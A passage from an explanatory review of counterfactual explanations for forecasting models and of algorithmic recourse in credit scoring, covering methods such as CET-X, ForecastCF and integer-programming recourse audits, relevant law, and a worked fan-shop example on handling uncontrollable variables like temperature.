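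Kinjo developed a method called CET-X for this setting. It assumes that a series $s_t$, such as weekly sales, depends on its own past $m$ values and on the past $n$ values of each of $K$ exogenous variables:

$$s_t = f(s_{t-1}, \dots, s_{t-m},\; \mathbf{z}_{t-1}, \dots, \mathbf{z}_{t-n}) + \varepsilon_t$$

$\mathbf{z}_t$ is the list of all $K$ exogenous values at time $t$, $z_{k,t}$ is the value of variable $k$, and $\varepsilon_t$ is random noise. The function $f$ can be a linear formula or a neural network. Every exogenous value enters with a delay of at least one period, so in this model a price cut made this week cannot affect sales until next week. This assumption suits advertising better than a one-day sale.

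CET-X changes the exogenous variables only in the $q$ periods before the final period $T$, from $T-q$ to $T-1$. With $q = 3$ and weekly data, it finds how those variables would have had to differ in the three weeks before the final week. Kinjo gives three reasons for keeping this window short. Forecast errors build up over many steps, each extra period adds $K$ more unknowns to the search, and advice about the past three months is easier to use than advice about the past ten years.

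CET-X then forecasts $s_{T-q}$ from recorded data. It uses that forecast and the changed exogenous values for period $T-q$ to forecast the next period, and so on until $T$. A change made early in the window can thus affect the final forecast by raising all the forecasts in between. The search cannot alter the forecast for $T-q$, because that forecast comes before any change can take effect.

To choose the changes, CET-X minimises

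$$\sum_{t=T-q}^{T} \omega_t\,(\bar{s}_t - \hat{s}_t)^2 \;+\; \lambda\, d(z', z)$$

where $\bar{s}_t$ is the wanted path, $\hat{s}_t$ is the forecast after the changes, and $z$ and $z'$ are the recorded and changed exogenous values. The weights $\omega_t$ say how much each period counts. Equal weights aim for the whole path, and a single weight on the last period ignores how sales got there. The distance $d$ can be the sum of squared changes, with a separate cost for each variable and period, and $\lambda$ sets how much the size of the changes counts against missing the target.

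Kinjo's loss treats the target as something to approach, not as a condition to meet. Applied to the fan shop with price and advertising free, it gives

$$(u, v) = \frac{20}{52 + \lambda}\,(6, 4)$$

When $\lambda$ is close to zero, the result is the restricted answer from the table. When $\lambda = 3$, the price cut is $2.18, advertising is $1,450 and the prediction is only about 119. A user of CET-X should therefore check the prediction for the suggested changes before acting on them.

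The restricted version solves only for the chosen exogenous variables. The others keep their recorded values but still feed the forecast. This lets users compare changing one variable with changing several together.

### The exact solution for a linear model

If $f$ is linear, nobody has to search. Write $g$ for the gaps between the wanted path and the original forecasts, and $B$ for the matrix that shows how much each forecast rises when each exogenous value rises by one unit. With $W$ holding the weights $\omega_t$ on its diagonal, the best changes are

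$$\Delta = (B^{\top} W B + \lambda I)^{-1} B^{\top} W g$$

This formula is Kinjo's solution rewritten in terms of changes. The changes move the forecasts by $B\Delta$, so the loss is $(g - B\Delta)^{\top} W (g - B\Delta) + \lambda \Delta^{\top}\Delta$, and setting its derivative to zero gives the formula. Holding a variable fixed means deleting its columns from $B$ before the calculation. The fan shop example has one forecast, with $B$ equal to the row $(6, 4)$ and $g$ equal to 20.

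A linear model with $\lambda$ above zero has exactly one best answer, but this isn't guaranteed for a neural network. Two searches can find different changes with similar losses, and a user who sees only one wouldn't know about the other.

### Testing the method where the answer is known

Kinjo first tested CET-X on artificial data from the model

$$s_t = 0.6\,s_{t-1} + 0.2\,z_{1,t-1} + 0.5\,z_{2,t-1} + \varepsilon_t$$

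The simulation produced 200 points. The two exogenous variables were independent random series with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the noise had a standard deviation of 0.1. Kinjo fitted a linear model and four kinds of neural network to the first 80% of the series, varying the number of past values used as inputs. The linear model with one past value of each variable, which matches the simulation's true structure, had the lowest error on the remaining 20%. Its mean squared error was 0.0117, close to the noise variance of 0.01, so a better model could hardly have reduced it.

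The target was 2, about two and a half standard deviations above the series' average. Kinjo then moved the window back through the data one period at a time, computed a counterfactual at each of 196 positions and averaged the changes:

| Exogenous variable | Three periods before the target | Two periods before | One period before |
|---|---|---|---|
| $z_1$ (coefficient 0.2) | 0.244 | 0.420 | 0.722 |
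| $z_2$ (coefficient 0.5) | 0.580 | 0.998 | 1.716 |

This pattern matches the algebra when the final period is what counts. One extra unit of $z_2$ raises the final forecast by 0.5 if it is added in the last period, by $0.5 \times 0.6 = 0.3$ if added one period earlier, and by 0.18 if added two periods earlier, because only 60% of the effect carries over each period. The least-squares answer makes each change proportional to its effect. In the table, the changes shrink by a factor of about 0.58 with each step back, close to 0.6, and the changes to $z_2$ are about 2.4 times those to $z_1$, close to the true ratio of 2.5. For a linear model, CET-X recovers both the relative strength of the variables and how their effects fade.

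The numerical answers matched the exact solution less well than they should have. In one comparison that aimed only at the final period, the search reached the same total loss, to within 0.0001, under three different optimiser settings, so it had clearly converged. Yet its answer differed from the exact solution by a mean absolute error of 0.21. Kinjo attributes this to the intermediate periods being free to vary, but that can't be the whole reason, because the problem has only one minimum. Some of the difference may arise because the model had to estimate its coefficients. More of it may come from the derivation, which, as printed, multiplies the matrix of carry-over effects by a column that repeats the starting value in every row, and so counts that value several times in the later forecasts. The version above avoids this by starting from the original forecasts.

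The method can stop short of its target. In the same comparison, the squared gap between the final forecast and the target was about 0.21, so the forecast was about 1.54 when the target was 2. In both this model and a nonlinear one, raising $\lambda$ made the input changes smaller and the gap larger.

In the nonlinear model, the exogenous variables entered mainly through their squares. The counterfactual changes to these variables averaged near zero, even for the variable with the stronger effect. When a variable works through its square, values above zero should go up and values below zero should go down, so the changes cancel in the average even if the variable matters. The spread of the changes was more informative, with a standard deviation in the last period of about 0.8 for the stronger variable and 0.3 for the weaker one. The best neural network also had a mean squared error of 0.10,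 ten times the noise variance, so these counterfactuals describe a model that reproduced the process only in part.

### Searches for sake

Kinjo tested the method on real data, using monthly Google search volumes in Japanese for the 61 months from February 2020 to February 2025. The task was to forecast searches for "sake", with searches for "washoku" (Japanese cuisine) and "nabe" (hot pot) as the exogenous variables. The most accurate model was a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a neural network that passes information from earlier steps in a sequence to later ones. Its input was the past two months of each series. Kinjo set $q$ to 4 and weighted all periods equally. The forecast with the changed inputs rose to the target, whereas the ordinary forecast declined.

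This shows that the search can work on a neural network trained on real data, though 61 months is very little data for such a network. It illustrates control less well, because no sake brewer can set how many people search for hot pot. Kinjo interprets a rise in these searches as making such food more available, which a business could influence, but the model has no variable for availability.

CET-X also measures how smoothly the suggested values change over time, because companies rarely change prices or budgets suddenly. It does this only after the search, and the loss has no term for smoothness, so the search may still propose an abrupt jump.

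### Looking back and looking ahead

In both tests, the changes applied to past periods. Kinjo did this deliberately, to investigate past causes. The owner of the fan shop could likewise review a disappointing month by asking what advertising in the previous three weeks would have brought sales up to 120, although it would be too late to buy that advertising.

The distance $d$ measures changes from recorded values. For planning ahead, though, next month's price and advertising have no recorded values yet, so Kinjo suggests measuring from the latest available value, an average of recent values, or a forecast of the exogenous variable itself.

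The choice of reference affects the advice. Suppose the shop took $2 off its fans last week for a one-off sale. If the latest value is the reference, a $2 discount counts as no change, and returning to the full price counts as a large one. The sale would have little effect on an average over recent weeks. A forecast makes sense for the temperature, which the owner has to predict anyway and which may turn out differently, but it is an odd choice for the price, which the owner sets. For inputs that the owner controls, the natural reference is the owner's existing plan, if there is one.

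### Other methods for forecasts

CET-X builds on ForecastCF, a method without exogenous variables that Wang, Miliou and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Counterfactual Explanations for Time Series Forecasting*. ForecastCF changes the past values of a single series until the forecasts fall within a chosen band. In their example, a shop sees a forecast based on its last 14 days of sales and wants the next 12 days to follow a rising trend. ForecastCF returns a different sales history that would have produced such a forecast. Wang and colleagues suggest that marketing or pricing could bring about such changes, but ForecastCF outputs only the sales values, not the actions needed to reach them.

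ForecastCF's loss has no term for distance. The search stays near the original series because it starts there and stops as soon as every forecast is inside the band, or after a set number of steps. ForecastCF's mask applies to forecasts rather than inputs. It ignores days whose forecast is already in the band, so that the search works on the others. The user cannot hold part of the history fixed. Wang and colleagues left exogenous variables to future work.

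The same Stockholm group took up that task in 2024 with COMET, a method for forecasting blood glucose. According to Meyer, COMET changes the past values of exogenous variables such as insulin, carbohydrates and exercise. Zhendong Wang's doctoral thesis extends the group's forecasting method with constraints specific to diabetes patients (Stockholm University, *Thesis defence*, 2024). These constraints come from medical knowledge about the disease, whereas CET-X lets the user choose any set of variables to change.

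Meyer argues that changing the past is of little use to a doctor, so it changes future inputs instead. One model forecasts both the glucose level and the exogenous variables, which is Kinjo's third suggestion. The search then adjusts the forecast insulin, carbohydrates or exercise until the predicted glucose enters a safe band, such as 80 to 140 mg/dL when the original forecast was heading for 200. The band starts near the patient's current level and moves gradually towards the desired one, so the search doesn't require an impossible drop in the first few minutes. A penalty also keeps the suggested treatment close to some sequence in past data. On one dataset of people with type 1 diabetes, a GRU model satisfied the clinical constraints 78% of the time while changing the inputs by 1.5% on average. These results are for predicted glucose, and Meyer says the recommendations still need clinical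 testing.

A user of Meyer's method can set a permitted range for each variable. A single range can fix a variable at a constant value, but not at forecast values that rise and fall. To keep next week's forecast temperatures unchanged, for example, the fan shop would need a gradient mask or a separate range for each day.

Glucose forecasting also shows that exogenous inputs aren't always controllable. *SSM-CGM* (2025) describes a glucose forecaster that lets users see what would happen if one input were different. It notes that people can plan activities but can't plan their heart rate minute by minute. Heart rate may enter the forecast in the same way as a planned meal, so a search that can change every exogenous variable could recommend a heart rate that the patient can't directly set. Changing only one input at a time is also a problem, since exercise affects several measurements together.

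All these searches start again for each new forecast. *ConTex* (Voets, Tercan and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a neural network once to produce the changes directly. Given a series, its current forecast and the desired outcome, the network outputs two numbers for each past time step. The first, between 0 and 1, determines whether the step should change, and the second determines by how much. Multiplying them gives the change. Training penalizes the network for missing the target, making large changes and changing many steps.

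This makes ConTex fast. In a test on daily cash-machine withdrawals, it needed about 0.007 seconds per case, while ForecastCF took 32 to 108 seconds, depending on the target's difficulty. Training ConTex took up to 70 minutes, but its total computation was still at least 12 times lower. ConTex also met more of the target in all 16 combinations of dataset and forecasting model. Its changes were often larger than ForecastCF's, but many of ForecastCF's small changes didn't reach the target. On the withdrawals data, ForecastCF placed only 32–62% of forecast days within the band, compared with more than 99% in its original tests. The original tests used different forecasting models and set each band relative to the series itself, which made the targets easier to reach.

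The network's mask resembles the gradient mask of a restricted search, but the network learns it, and the user can't set it. It also covers time steps in a single series, not different variables such as price and weather. A user could set some of its values to zero after training, but the network would have computed the remaining changes to work together with the deleted ones. To hold inputs fixed properly, the network would need to receive the user's restrictions during training so that it could learn to compensate for them.

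## How does this relate to recourse, and what if no permitted change is enough?

If the fan shop's owner has no money for advertising and refuses to cut the price by more than $3, no permitted change raises the prediction to 120. The owner can settle for 118 fans, accept a deeper price cut or commission a better model. A loan applicant in a similar position has none of these options, because the lender chose the model and its threshold. The lender will keep refusing the applicant as long as it uses them.

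The usual formulation of this problem comes from *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification* (Ustun, Spangher and Liu, 2019), which defines recourse as a person's ability to obtain a desired outcome from a fixed model by changing actionable inputs. In the terms used so far, a person has recourse if at least one restricted counterfactual exists that changes only inputs they can change themselves. If none exists, the person has a fixed prediction.

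### The cheapest change that reverses a decision

Ustun and colleagues study linear classifiers, which add up the weighted inputs and approve anyone whose total is at least zero. For a refused person with inputs $x$, they look for the cheapest change that leads to approval:

$$\min_{a} \; \text{cost}(a; x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x + a) = +1, \quad a \in A(x)$$

Here $a$ lists the change to each input, and the action set $A(x)$ contains every change the constraints allow from $x$. The set depends on the starting point $x$ because, for example, a person can gain a doctorate but cannot lose one.

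Nobody can hold half a credit card, so Ustun and colleagues write the search as an integer program, in which some unknowns must be whole numbers:

$$\min \sum_{j \in J_A} \sum_{k=1}^{m_j} c_{jk} v_{jk} \quad \text{subject to} \quad s + \sum_{j \in J_A} w_j a_j \ge 0, \quad a_j = \sum_{k=1}^{m_j} a_{jk} v_{jk}, \quad u_j + \sum_{k=1}^{m_j} v_{jk} = 1$$

$J_A$ is the set of actionable inputs, so the search excludes immutable ones. For each actionable input $j$, the analyst lists the permitted changes $a_{j1}, a_{j2}, \dots$ and calculates their costs $c_{jk}$ beforehand. The switches $v_{jk}$ and $u_j$ are each 0 or 1. The first condition requires the changes to bring the score up to at least zero, where $s$ is the applicant's present score and $w_j$ is the weight of input $j$. The last condition requires exactly one switch to be on for each input, either a $v_{jk}$, which selects the change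 $a_{jk}$, or $u_j$, which leaves the input alone.

Audits measure the difficulty of a set of changes by the largest percentile shift among the changed inputs. A value of 0.25 means the person must move at least one input by 25 percentiles, for instance from the 50th percentile of income to the 75th. Standard software solved each case in under a tenth of a second.

The software also reports when no solution exists, which matters as much for recourse as the solution itself. A gradient search that stops short of its target doesn't prove that no change works, because it may have missed one. An integer-programming solver that finds no solution has ruled out every combination in the action set. For a linear classifier whose inputs have separate limits, a reader can check this result by hand by setting every actionable input to whichever end of its range raises the score most. If the total is still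 negative, no permitted change works. This check uses only the ends of each range, so dividing a continuous input such as income into steps can't make the solver wrongly report that no solution exists, as long as the steps include both ends.

Where solutions do exist, running the program repeatedly produces a list of them, which Ustun and colleagues call a flipset. After each run, a new constraint forbids the combination of inputs that the last answer changed, and the process continues until there are enough answers or none remain. One person in their credit-card data could have qualified by making a most recent payment of $790 instead of nothing, by having a zero balance in four of the past six months instead of one, or by combining a payment of $515 with two zero-balance months.

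### When is recourse guaranteed?

The same paper has three results on when a linear classifier gives everyone recourse. All three assume that the classifier approves some people and refuses others.

In the first case, every input is actionable. If people can move each input to any value from any starting value, a refused person can copy the inputs of someone the classifier approves, so everyone has recourse.

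In the second case, one actionable input with a nonzero weight has no limit in either direction. A large enough change to it outweighs everything else, so everyone again has recourse, at least in theory. For example, an applicant who could qualify by raising their income from $50,000 to $1 million counts as having recourse. Ustun and colleagues still prefer loose limits, because tight ones could make a prediction look unchangeable when it isn't, and an audit will show absurd demands as very high costs.

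The third covers the common case, in which all inputs have limits and at least one is immutable. Some people may then have no recourse. Suppose a lender gives one point each for a savings account, a guarantor and a year without late payments, deducts two points from anyone who has ever defaulted on a loan, and requires three points for approval. An applicant who has defaulted can earn all three points and still end up with only one. Even a half-point deduction would disqualify them, because approval requires every available point.

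Such a classifier may be the most accurate one available. If a past default predicts later ones well enough, leaving it out will cost the lender money. Accuracy therefore doesn't guarantee recourse. Transparency doesn't either, because the applicant could read the whole scoring rule and still be unable to satisfy it.

### Three credit audits

In their first audit, Ustun and colleagues used records of 30,000 credit-card customers to predict who would default on a payment. They trained several versions of a logistic regression, a linear model that outputs probabilities, with increasingly strong penalties on the number of inputs it used. The penalty hardly affected the error rate. With weak penalties everyone had recourse, but stronger ones removed actionable inputs from the model, so fewer people had recourse, and the median cost for those who did rose from 0.20 to 0.39. By rerunning the audit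 with different action sets, the researchers traced the missing recourse to one immutable input, which recorded whether a person had *ever* defaulted. They suggest replacing it with an input for a *recent* default, which can change as time passes.

The second audit concerned young adults, who are often missing from lenders' data because they have little credit history. Ustun and colleagues trained one model on 112,500 people and another on the same group without the 14,380 people under 35. They set both models to approve a tenth of applicants. For young adults, the median cost of recourse was 0.14 under the first model and 0.66 under the second. Both models used the same inputs and action sets, so the difference came from the training data.

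The third found that recourse could be harder for one gender than the other in German credit data, even when men and women had similar predicted risk and the model did not use gender. The flipsets from this audit also show that recourse can be of little use. One way for a man to qualify was to borrow $3,684 instead of $15,857, repay it in 21 months instead of 36, and get a telephone.

### Checking models that are not linear

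Most lenders' data suits more complicated models, for which no simple sum settles the matter. Kothari, Kulynych and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction Without Preclusion*, separate the question of what a person can reach from the question of what the model predicts there. They first list every combination of inputs that the person can reach:

$$R_A(x) = \{\, x + a \;:\; a \in A(x) \,\}$$

They then query the model at each point in this reachable set. If any point brings approval, the person has recourse; otherwise, the prediction is fixed. This works with any kind of model, and the lender can reuse the same reachable sets for every model it wants to compare.

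Their smallest example has two yes-or-no inputs: whether someone has applied before and whether they are 60 or older. Both can change only from no to yes, so a returning applicant who is 60 or older can't change either one. Of the 42 such people in the example's data, 27 failed to repay. The most accurate model refuses all 42, including the 15 who repaid, and none of them can do anything to change the decision.

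Reachable sets grow very quickly with the number of inputs, so the method splits the inputs into groups that can change independently, lists the possibilities within each group and combines them. Sometimes a lender can skip the queries. Suppose a tenth of all borrowers who repaid have inputs that a certain applicant could reach. A model that refused all of those points would wrongly refuse at least a tenth of those borrowers, so any model with a lower rate of wrong refusals on the same data must approve at least one point the applicant could reach.

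Kothari and colleagues audited three kinds of model on three public lending datasets. XGBoost, in the last column, builds a model from many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before it. The figures are shares of the people each model refused.

| Data | Fixed under logistic regression | Fixed under random forest | Fixed under XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home-equity credit (5,842 people) | 22.2% | 31.3% | 22.3% |
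| German credit (1,000) | 7.4% | 28.6% | 7.1% |
| Give Me Some Credit (120,268) | 15.6% | 0.2% | 16.5% |

These rates account only for constraints nobody would dispute, for example that an applicant gets older as their account history gets longer. Real applicants face many other limits, so the true rates are probably higher.

Dropping such constraints can make applicants appear to have recourse when they don't. When Kothari and colleagues ran the 2019 integer program on the home-equity data with only one-way and whole-number limits, about 99% of refused applicants appeared to have recourse. Even with all the limits it could apply to single inputs, the program gave 41% of them advice that broke a constraint linking several inputs. DiCE, a popular program for generating counterfactuals, also missed recourse that existed. For the XGBoost model, it found nothing for 42.7% of refused applicants,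 about half of whom did have recourse.

Leaving out a real constraint makes the action set too large. If no action in the larger set changes the prediction, none in the true set does either, so a proof that the prediction is fixed still holds. However, an action suggested from the larger set may not be possible. For this reason, Kothari and colleagues recommend using audits to expose harmful models and warn against using them to certify safe ones. Adding a constraint that doesn't exist makes the action set too small, which could lead an audit to conclude wrongly that people have no options.

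A prediction that no permitted change can alter can be desirable. For example, a platform that screens for automated accounts wants its verdicts to stay the same when a spammer edits a profile.

### Single changes that work

A lender may want to tell refused applicants which inputs to work on without setting out a full plan. Cheon, Wernerfelt and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, propose scoring each input by the share of permitted changes to it that succeed:

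$$\mu_j(x) = \frac{1}{|R_j(x)|} \sum_{x' \in R_j(x)} \mathbb{1}[f(x') = \text{approve}]$$

$R_j(x)$ is the set of points the person can reach by changing only input $j$ and whatever must change as a result. The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 for an approval and 0 otherwise.

In their example, a model refuses a 24-year-old with three loans and no guarantor. Reducing the loans to two or zero brings approval, but reducing them to one does not, so the number of loans scores 2/3. Finding a guarantor is the only possible change to the guarantor input, and it brings approval, so that input scores 1. Age can't be changed, so it scores 0. A score of 1 doesn't mean a change is easy, since the applicant may not know anyone willing to act as guarantor. The score of 2/3 also doesn't show that stopping at one loan would fail, which the applicant badly needs to know.

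US lenders commonly choose the reasons in their refusal letters with attribution methods such as SHAP. To test whether these reasons help, Cheon and colleagues generated explanations listing up to four top-scoring inputs for everyone their models refused. They then checked whether changing any one of the listed inputs by itself could get the person approved. The table gives their results for logistic regression.

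| Data | Refused people whom some single change would help | SHAP lists at least one such input | SHAP restricted to actionable inputs does so |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home-equity credit | 41.0% | 22.7% | 29.7% |
| German credit | 74.2% | 0.0% | 34.9% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 72.4% | 53.2% | 66.9% |

On the home-equity data, 77.3% of SHAP explanations named no input that would help if changed alone. Much of this was unavoidable, because for 59% of refused applicants no single change would have worked. Either their predictions were fixed or they needed to change several inputs together. The German results are stronger evidence against SHAP, because many people there could have been helped by a single change and SHAP didn't identify one for any of them. Removing immutable inputs from the list improved the results on all three datasets, but many people still got useless advice, because changing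 an input doesn't always alter the decision.

An explanation that names a useful input can still mislead an applicant if it doesn't say which way to change the input and by how much. Under an XGBoost model, one applicant who was using 99% of their available credit would have qualified by cutting this to 66%, but not to 55%. Another, with a monthly income of $4,100, could qualify through a change in income only if they earned at least $581 *less*.

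Cheon and colleagues also report fixed predictions for 53.1% of the people whom their XGBoost model refused on the home-equity data, against 22.3% in the earlier audit. The two papers agree exactly on the other two model types, so the most likely cause is that they trained different XGBoost models. Kothari and colleagues recommended XGBoost over a random forest on these data because the two were about equally accurate and XGBoost left fewer people without recourse. The later figures would reverse that advice. Knowing the type of model isn't enough, so a lender has to audit the particular model it plans to use.

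### Continuous inputs and whole groups

Because nobody can list every possible income, Cheon, Stewart and colleagues (2025), in *Responsiveness Verification*, draw reachable points at random and give a statistical guarantee. If at least a share $\tau$ of the reachable points would bring the wanted prediction, the chance that $n$ random draws all miss is at most $(1-\tau)^n$. To be 95% confident that fewer than one point in a hundred works, an auditor needs 299 draws without a success. This doesn't prove that no change works, because the draws could have missed a rare one that does.

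They applied the test to a model that predicts whether people leaving prison in New York State will be arrested again within three years. The action set allowed the number of prior arrests to fall to zero. Nobody can erase their arrests, but the researchers could use this change to test whether a clean record would have made a difference. It made almost none for 17.3% of the people predicted to be arrested again. The researchers then relaxed one constraint at a time to see which mattered most, and found that the predictions depended mainly on age at release and a marker for drug abuse. They conclude that removing these inputs would largely solve the problem. But a retrained model might pick up the same information from other inputs.

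Checking people one at a time can miss groups who are absent from the data. In *Understanding Fixed Predictions via Confined Regions*, Lawless, Weng and colleagues (2025) therefore test whole regions of possible inputs before anyone uses the model. They call a region confined if everyone in it would have a fixed prediction. According to the *Responsiveness Verification* paper, they showed that a risk score developed by Pennsylvania's sentencing commission predicted reoffending for every male defendant under 21, whatever his criminal history. Outside auditors had examined this simple score more than once without noticing the problem.

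### Building models that leave people a way to qualify

The easiest remedies are to choose the model with the fewest fixed predictions from equally accurate ones, and to replace permanent marks with temporary ones, as with the default record. Other methods change how the model learns.

*Counterfactual training* is one of these. In *Counterfactual Training*, Altmeyer, Buszydlik and colleagues (2026) generate counterfactuals for some of the training examples while the model is learning, and penalise the model when these counterfactuals look unlike real examples of the wanted class. The method ignores any mismatch in immutable inputs such as age, so the model can reduce the penalty only through inputs that people can change. They prove that this makes linear classifiers less sensitive to an immutable input relative to the other inputs, under fairly strict assumptions about the data.

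The average distance to a counterfactual fell by about 18% across nine datasets when age or another chosen input was held fixed. It fell on six datasets, rose on two and showed no clear change on one. Accuracy stayed about the same on most of the datasets.

Results on the two lending datasets were less encouraging. On Give Me Some Credit, the distance fell by 66%, but accuracy dropped noticeably and the measured sensitivity to age rose. On the credit-card data, sensitivity to age fell to zero, but the distance rose by 18% and the search succeeded in only 74% of cases, compared with all cases under ordinary training. Altmeyer and colleagues point out that longer searches would find more. Still, making a model ignore age and making its decisions easier to change are evidently separate goals. Altmeyer and colleagues also warn that an input people can change may stand in for one they can't.

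In *CERBO*, Hossain, Fuad and colleagues (2026) aim at recourse directly. Their method builds a model from decision trees. The lender sets in advance what share of refused people should have recourse and how much effort it may require, measured as the sum of the percentile shifts in all changed inputs. After adding each tree, the program counts the refused people in the training data for whom it can already prove that a change within the effort limit exists. If their share is below the lender's target, the program gives recourse more weight when it builds the next tree.

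The loss in accuracy can be small. On home-equity data with an effort limit of 0.1, an ordinary XGBoost model was 72.8% accurate, and a search found changes within that limit for 9% of the people it refused. The CERBO model was 71.9% accurate, and 91% of the people it refused had such changes. Most of the people without recourse under the XGBoost model would presumably have had some with a higher limit, so these figures are not comparable with the rates of fixed predictions above.

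Another result from Hossain and colleagues shows how this approach can go wrong. On census data, CERBO gave recourse to nearly everyone because the cost measure in that test assigned almost no cost to raising a person's capital gains from $0 to $1. They did not count the result. A lender that trained for low-cost recourse with a careless cost measure could approve people for changes just as trivial.

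All of this assumes that the model stays the same while the applicant acts on the advice, and lenders retrain their models regularly. Turbal, Voitsitska and Semenova (2026), in *ElliCE*, look for changes that would work under every model whose error on the training data is nearly as low as the current one's. For a linear model with fitted weights $\hat\theta$, the changed inputs $x'$ must satisfy

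$$\hat\theta^{\top} x' - \sqrt{2\varepsilon \, x'^{\top} H^{-1} x'} \;\ge\; t$$

The first term is the current model's score, and $t$ is the score needed for approval. The square root is a safety margin that grows with $\varepsilon$, the extra error a model can have and still count as nearly as good, and with how loosely the data determine the weights that matter for $x'$, which the matrix $H$ measures. The guarantee holds for an approximation of the set of good models and does not cover a lender that changes its inputs or raises its threshold. The margin also makes the target harder to reach, so some applicants who have recourse under the current model will have no change that reaches it.

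### What the law requires

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires lenders to give refused applicants the "principal reasons" for the decision. The duty is about half a century old, and Hossain and colleagues still described it as current in November 2026. It is partly meant to help people obtain credit later, but it does not require reasons that they can act on. The official commentary on the rule lets a lender write "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short. A letter that lists four immutable inputs can comply if those were the real reasons.

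The European Court of Justice came closer to requiring counterfactual explanations in February 2025, when it ruled on the refused mobile-phone contract (C-203/22). The ruling is a binding interpretation of the GDPR's right of access, but it does not make counterfactual explanations compulsory, and a lender that chose to give one could still use a change in the applicant's age.

When a high-risk AI system, such as one for credit scoring, plays a part in a decision that seriously affects someone, Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives that person a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the decision's main elements. The article does not mention what the person could do differently. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, the article applies from 2 August 2026, although the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone the main requirements for high-risk systems.

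None of these rules requires a lender to find out whether a refused applicant has recourse. Ustun and colleagues proposed requiring either an audit of each model on the population it will be used to assess or a flipset with each refusal. For fixed predictions, *Feature Responsiveness Scores* suggests that a lender could withhold the usual explanation and alert the model's developers or a regulator instead. Alerting them makes sense, but withholding the reasons would breach the American rule and hurt the applicants who most need those reasons. Applicants who can't qualify by changing anything can still challenge the decision, but to do so they need to know what it was based on.

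## What should be done with variables nobody can control?

The fan shop's restricted counterfactuals have so far kept the temperature at its forecast value. Forecasts can be wrong, though, and the weather may also affect how well advertising works. Suppose a better model of weekly sales, with fans at their regular price, is

$$f(v, w) = 100 + 4v + 3w + 0.5vw$$

As before, $v$ is extra advertising in thousands of dollars and $w$ is how many degrees warmer the week is than forecast. With the new last term, each $1,000 of advertising sells an extra half a fan per degree of warmth, perhaps because people pay more attention to advertisements for fans when they are hot. To sell 120 fans at a given temperature, the owner needs

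$$v = \frac{20 - 3w}{4 + 0.5w}$$

The required advertising budget is 5 at the forecast temperature, 2.8 if the week is two degrees warmer, and 8.67 if it is two degrees colder. Cold weather raises the budget more than warm weather lowers it, because cold reduces sales and also weakens the advertising needed to recover them.

The owner usually has to choose a budget before knowing the temperature. The table shows what the model predicts under different treatments.

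| Treatment of the temperature | Extra advertising (thousands) | Sales if 2° colder | Sales if as forecast | Sales if 2° warmer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold it at last week's value, 3° above the forecast | 2 | 100 | 108 | 116 |
| Use the forecast | 5 | 109 | 120 | 131 |
| Average over a colder and a warmer week, equally likely | 5 | 109 | 120 | 131 |
| Guard against the colder week | 8.67 | 120 | 135 | 149 |
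| Give separate advice for each week | 8.67, 5 or 2.8 | 120 | 120 | 120 |

### What each treatment assumes

Holding the temperature at its observed value makes sense for explaining past results. An owner who wants to know what would have rescued last month's sales can look up last month's temperatures. Next week's temperature hasn't been observed yet, so it needs a stand-in. One that Kinjo lists for future inputs is the latest observed value, which works for things that change slowly, such as the number of people living nearby, but badly for weather. In the table, $2,000 of advertising looks sufficient at last week's temperature, but the shop falls 12 fans short if the forecast is right.

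Using a forecast means assuming that it will be right, or that its errors will be small or easy to correct. The resulting advice is simple, but it leaves out the risk. An owner told only to "spend $5,000" wouldn't know that a cold week would bring sales down to 109.

Averaging requires a probability for each possible temperature, and the owner then looks for the smallest budget whose average prediction is 120. Here the result is the same as with the forecast, because at any fixed budget predicted sales are a straight line in $w$, so the warm and cold weeks cancel out. If extreme weather of either kind kept shoppers at home, subtracting $0.5w^2$ from sales, the line would be curved and the weeks would no longer cancel. Using the forecast would still give a budget of $5,000, but average sales at that budget would be only 118, and the owner would need $5,500 to reach 120.

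An average suits a decision that the owner repeats many times, because extra sales in warm weeks make up for the shortfall in cold weeks. It is a poor guide when something depends on reaching 120 in one particular week. When warm and cold weeks are equally likely, budgets of $2,800 and $5,000 both reach the target half the time, so an owner who cares only about reaching it gains nothing from the extra $2,200.

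Guarding against the worst case doesn't require probabilities, but someone has to decide how bad the worst case is. If it is a week three degrees colder than forecast instead of two, the budget rises from $8,670 to $11,600. Guarding against the worst case is worth the money when missing the target would be very costly, for example if the shop would lose a supplier's discount.

One compromise between the average and the worst case is conditional value-at-risk, the average over a chosen share of the worst outcomes. *Explainable Data-Driven Optimization* (Forel, Parmentier and Vidal, 2023), a paper on explaining planning decisions, includes this measure. Suppose the forecast is right half the time, and the week is two degrees colder than forecast a quarter of the time and two degrees warmer a quarter of the time. To average 120 fans over the worst half of outcomes, the owner would need about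 $6,570.

Separate advice for each scenario always reaches the target if the owner learns the temperature before spending the money. If the radio station accepts last-minute bookings, the owner can wait and then buy $2,800 or $8,670 of advertising, depending on the temperature. If the two scenarios are equally likely, this costs $5,730 on average, about $2,900 less than always preparing for the cold. Often only part of a decision can wait. Forel and colleagues also cover these two-stage problems, in which the planner makes one decision now and another after the uncertainty is resolved.

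### Settings that depend less on the weather

The owner can also look for a plan whose results vary less with the temperature. Manufacturers have long done something similar, called robust design, which the Japanese engineer Genichi Taguchi promoted in the early 1980s. Taguchi distinguished *control factors*, the inputs that engineers normally keep fixed but can reset, from *noise factors*, which vary while the process runs. Some noise factors can be controlled. *Reducing Variation in an Existing Process with Robust Parameter Design* (Asilahijani, Steiner and MacKay, 2009) gives the example of molten iron, whose pouring temperature a foundry could control more tightly if it paid to do so.

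With one control factor $x$ and one noise factor $Z$, their model of the output is

$$Y = b_0 + b_2 x + (b_1 + b_3 x)Z + R$$

where $R$ is the variation from everything else. The expression in brackets is the effect of one unit of noise. If $b_3$ is zero, this effect is always $b_1$, and no choice of $x$ can change it. If $b_3$ is not zero, the control factor and the noise factor interact, and engineers can choose an $x$ that brings the bracket closer to zero. The noise varies as much as before but has less effect on the output.

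The fan shop's model has this form, with advertising as the control factor and temperature as the noise factor. Each degree changes sales by $3 + 0.5v$ fans. The interaction works against the owner because advertising makes sales more sensitive to the weather. One degree changes sales by 3 fans without extra advertising and by 5.5 fans with $5,000 of it.

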